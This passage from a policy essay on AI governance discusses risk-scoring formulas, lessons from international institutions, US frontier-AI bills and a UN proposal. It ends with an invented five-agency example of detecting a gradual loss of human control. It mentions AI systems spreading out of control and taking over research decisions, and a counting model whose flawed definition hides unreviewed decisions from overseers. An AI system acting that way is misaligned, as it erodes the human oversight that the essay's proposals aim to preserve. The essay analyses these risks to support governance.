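The other layer sets safety requirements by formula. A model's potential for damage is its computing power multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently it acts and one for how widely its effects reach. For example, a model trained with 100 units of computing power that scores 0.9 for independence and 0.1 for reach gets 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. A model with the same computing power that scores 0.5 and 0.8 gets 40, so its developer has to arrange more testing and more audits and release it more slowly. A completely isolated model would otherwise score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for reach.

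Models that have had little testing would also face stricter requirements. The formula gives testers' hours more weight if they are independent and have good access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's internal workings counts five times as much as an hour spent only sending it questions, so 100 hours from a perfectly independent tester who can only ask questions would count as 20. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced quickly.

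These ideas are useful for noticing and pooling, but Mehta was candid about their limits. Neither of the American agencies in the plan has the power to demand reports or enforce the requirements. Companies could game the scores, as banks have done with their own risk estimates, and Mehta recognized that precise-looking scores might give false assurance. Central banks can lend in a financial panic, but nothing similar could rescue a society from an AI system that had spread out of control.

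The formula could also miss a gradual loss of control because Mehta measures reach relative to the most widely used model of the day. If organizations everywhere doubled the decisions they gave to AI, and every model's use grew at the same rate, no reach score would change. The models might also pass every test of good behavior. Kulveit and colleagues stressed that society can gradually lose control even while each AI system does what its user asked. The system would also need to measure how many decisions people still make themselves.

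### What older international bodies suggest

Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020, when governments were still arguing over whether to have an international AI panel, so their paper is most useful now for its historical examples. They found that centralizing governance makes it more powerful. Trade rules under the World Trade Organization became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might conflict with them. Treaties can work at cross-purposes when no body sits above them. The ozone treaty encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

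Centralizing takes a long time and means losing either members or ambition. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. A global AI body would probably face the same choice between strict rules for a few countries and loose rules for all.

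Separate bodies can also consolidate over time. Many regional and specialized trade agreements came under the World Trade Organization, although this took decades. Cihon and colleagues feared that governments might set up a badly designed central body and then be unable to replace it, which they called "a fate worse than fragmentation." They recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, or filled gaps on their own.

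By 2025 the results were mixed. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, found that the rules were becoming more fragmented, with more than 200 American laws and regulations and over 1,400 technical and other standards related to AI. Companies were unsure which applied to them. Faveri and colleagues, like Mengesha, wanted compatible rules rather than a single authority. Compatible rules would reduce the confusion, but they would not cover a risk that every set of rules omits.

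### Proposals for a stronger center

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have experts evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a much broader proposal, urging countries to develop a common framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

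| Proposal | Noticing | Pooling | Agreeing what to do | Making everyone hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Results go to one regulator | The government sets safety standards | It can block models, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations test models | Results go to one regulator | The regulator rules on each model | No release without approval |
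| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations test models | Results go to one regulator | No binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |
| UN framework | Common methods of testing | A scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence | Countries negotiate common minimum standards | No power of its own so far |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a loss of control. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three, partly because the regulator could require developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." In effect, the regulator could forbid a company to let AI run all of its AI research, a restraint that no voluntary network could guarantee. But the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Under it, the government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other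 powers would begin only after 18 months.

All three bills focus on developers and their models. None would obviously help if a bank, a court or a ministry slowly handed its decisions to a model that had passed every test. An owner of AI safety in this sense would still not be responsible for the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues described.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so they are also less centralized than they look. By contrast, the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards in July to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If one of the new bills passed, the United States would have a polycentric system with a strong federal regulator and several active states.

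The best argument for the UN's involvement is that American law can't restrain a laboratory in China. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, which describes a weakest-link task. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. These would help countries check on one another, which could be enough if they mainly fear being cheated. If they would rather race ahead whatever the others do, the framework would need penalties, which governments themselves would have to agree to.

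### Five agencies in an invented country

An example with an invented country, agencies and figures can show where these arrangements would differ. Each agency counts one kind of decision and records how many take effect without a person reviewing them.

| Agency | Decisions it counts | Unreviewed at the start | Rise each year | Unreviewed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Hiring and firing | 20% | 6 points | 50% |
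| Finance | Approving or refusing loans | 40% | 5 points | 65% |
| Defense audit | Military purchases | 10% | 4 points | 30% |
| Elections | Removing names from voter rolls | 10% | 3 points | 25% |
| AI safety | Research choices in AI companies | 35% | 7 points | 70% |

Each agency would investigate a rise of 10 points in a year. In normal times, each agency has a rise of 3 points or more about one year in five, so a 3-point rise is not unusual.

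Suppose first that the agencies work separately. The labor agency attributes its 6-point rise to a shortage of personnel managers, and the finance regulator thinks banks are cutting costs. Both explanations are true. The next year, each agency compares the new figure with the last one, finds another modest rise and again does nothing. After five years, AI systems make half of all hiring and firing decisions and 70% of the research choices without review, and no agency has raised an alarm. The agencies could have avoided part of this without cooperating if each had compared its figures with the first year's. The rises in labor, finance and AI safety would then have reached 10 points in the second year. But each agency would still have seen a problem only in its own field and looked for a remedy there.

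If a single Office of Human Control were responsible for the whole problem, with a legal right to all five sets of figures, its analysts could see by the end of the first year that all five were moving in the same direction. With an alert director who had the government's support, the office could order human review of important decisions in all five fields by the second year, faster than any committee. But the director might delay, because the economy is growing and acting would mean admitting that the problem arose while the office was in charge. If the director asked for two more years of data, the average rise would be 15 points by the end of that time, and nobody else would have the full set of figures needed to object.

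In the third version, the five agencies keep their own staff and powers but publish their figures in a common table. They have also agreed that if at least four of the five figures rise by 3 points or more in the same year, each agency must pick 100 automated decisions at random and ask the organizations responsible to explain and, if necessary, reverse them. If more than 20 of the 100 fail this test, the agency must use a power it named in advance.

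If the rises were unrelated, four or more would coincide in only about 0.7% of years, or once in 150 years. The trigger goes off at the end of the first year, even though the separate agencies saw nothing unusual. The changes then probably have a common cause, but a good new product could have the same effect, so the agreed response is to run a test rather than impose a ban.

In a hypothetical case, 12 decisions fail the test in labor, 31 in finance, 25 in defense, 8 in elections and 40 in AI research. Labor and elections need no further action. The finance regulator makes banks hold extra capital until they can explain their loans, and the defense auditor refuses to approve the purchases. The AI safety institute has the worst result but can only publish it, because it has no power to halt anything. The linked agencies have noticed the problem and pooled their evidence as early as an ideal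 single office would have, without depending on one director's willingness to act. They have restrained two of the three fields that needed it. A law like the SAFE AI Act might give the institute the power to restrain the third, which more information-sharing would not do.

The advantage disappears if the agencies all make the same mistake. Suppose all five use the same AI model to count unreviewed decisions, and the model treats a decision as reviewed whenever an employee has clicked "approve." The count barely rises, and the trigger never goes off. The single office would make the same mistake with the same model. But if one of the linked agencies sent inspectors to watch employees at work, the inspectors might see people approving a decision every two seconds, and the other agencies would have reason to check their own figures.

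Starting late would be harder to correct. Suppose the agencies set up their common table ten years later, when the treasury gets most of its revenue from AI companies and few voters can strike because few have jobs. Even with accurate figures and a working trigger, the five agencies would be asking the government to restrict the companies that fund it.
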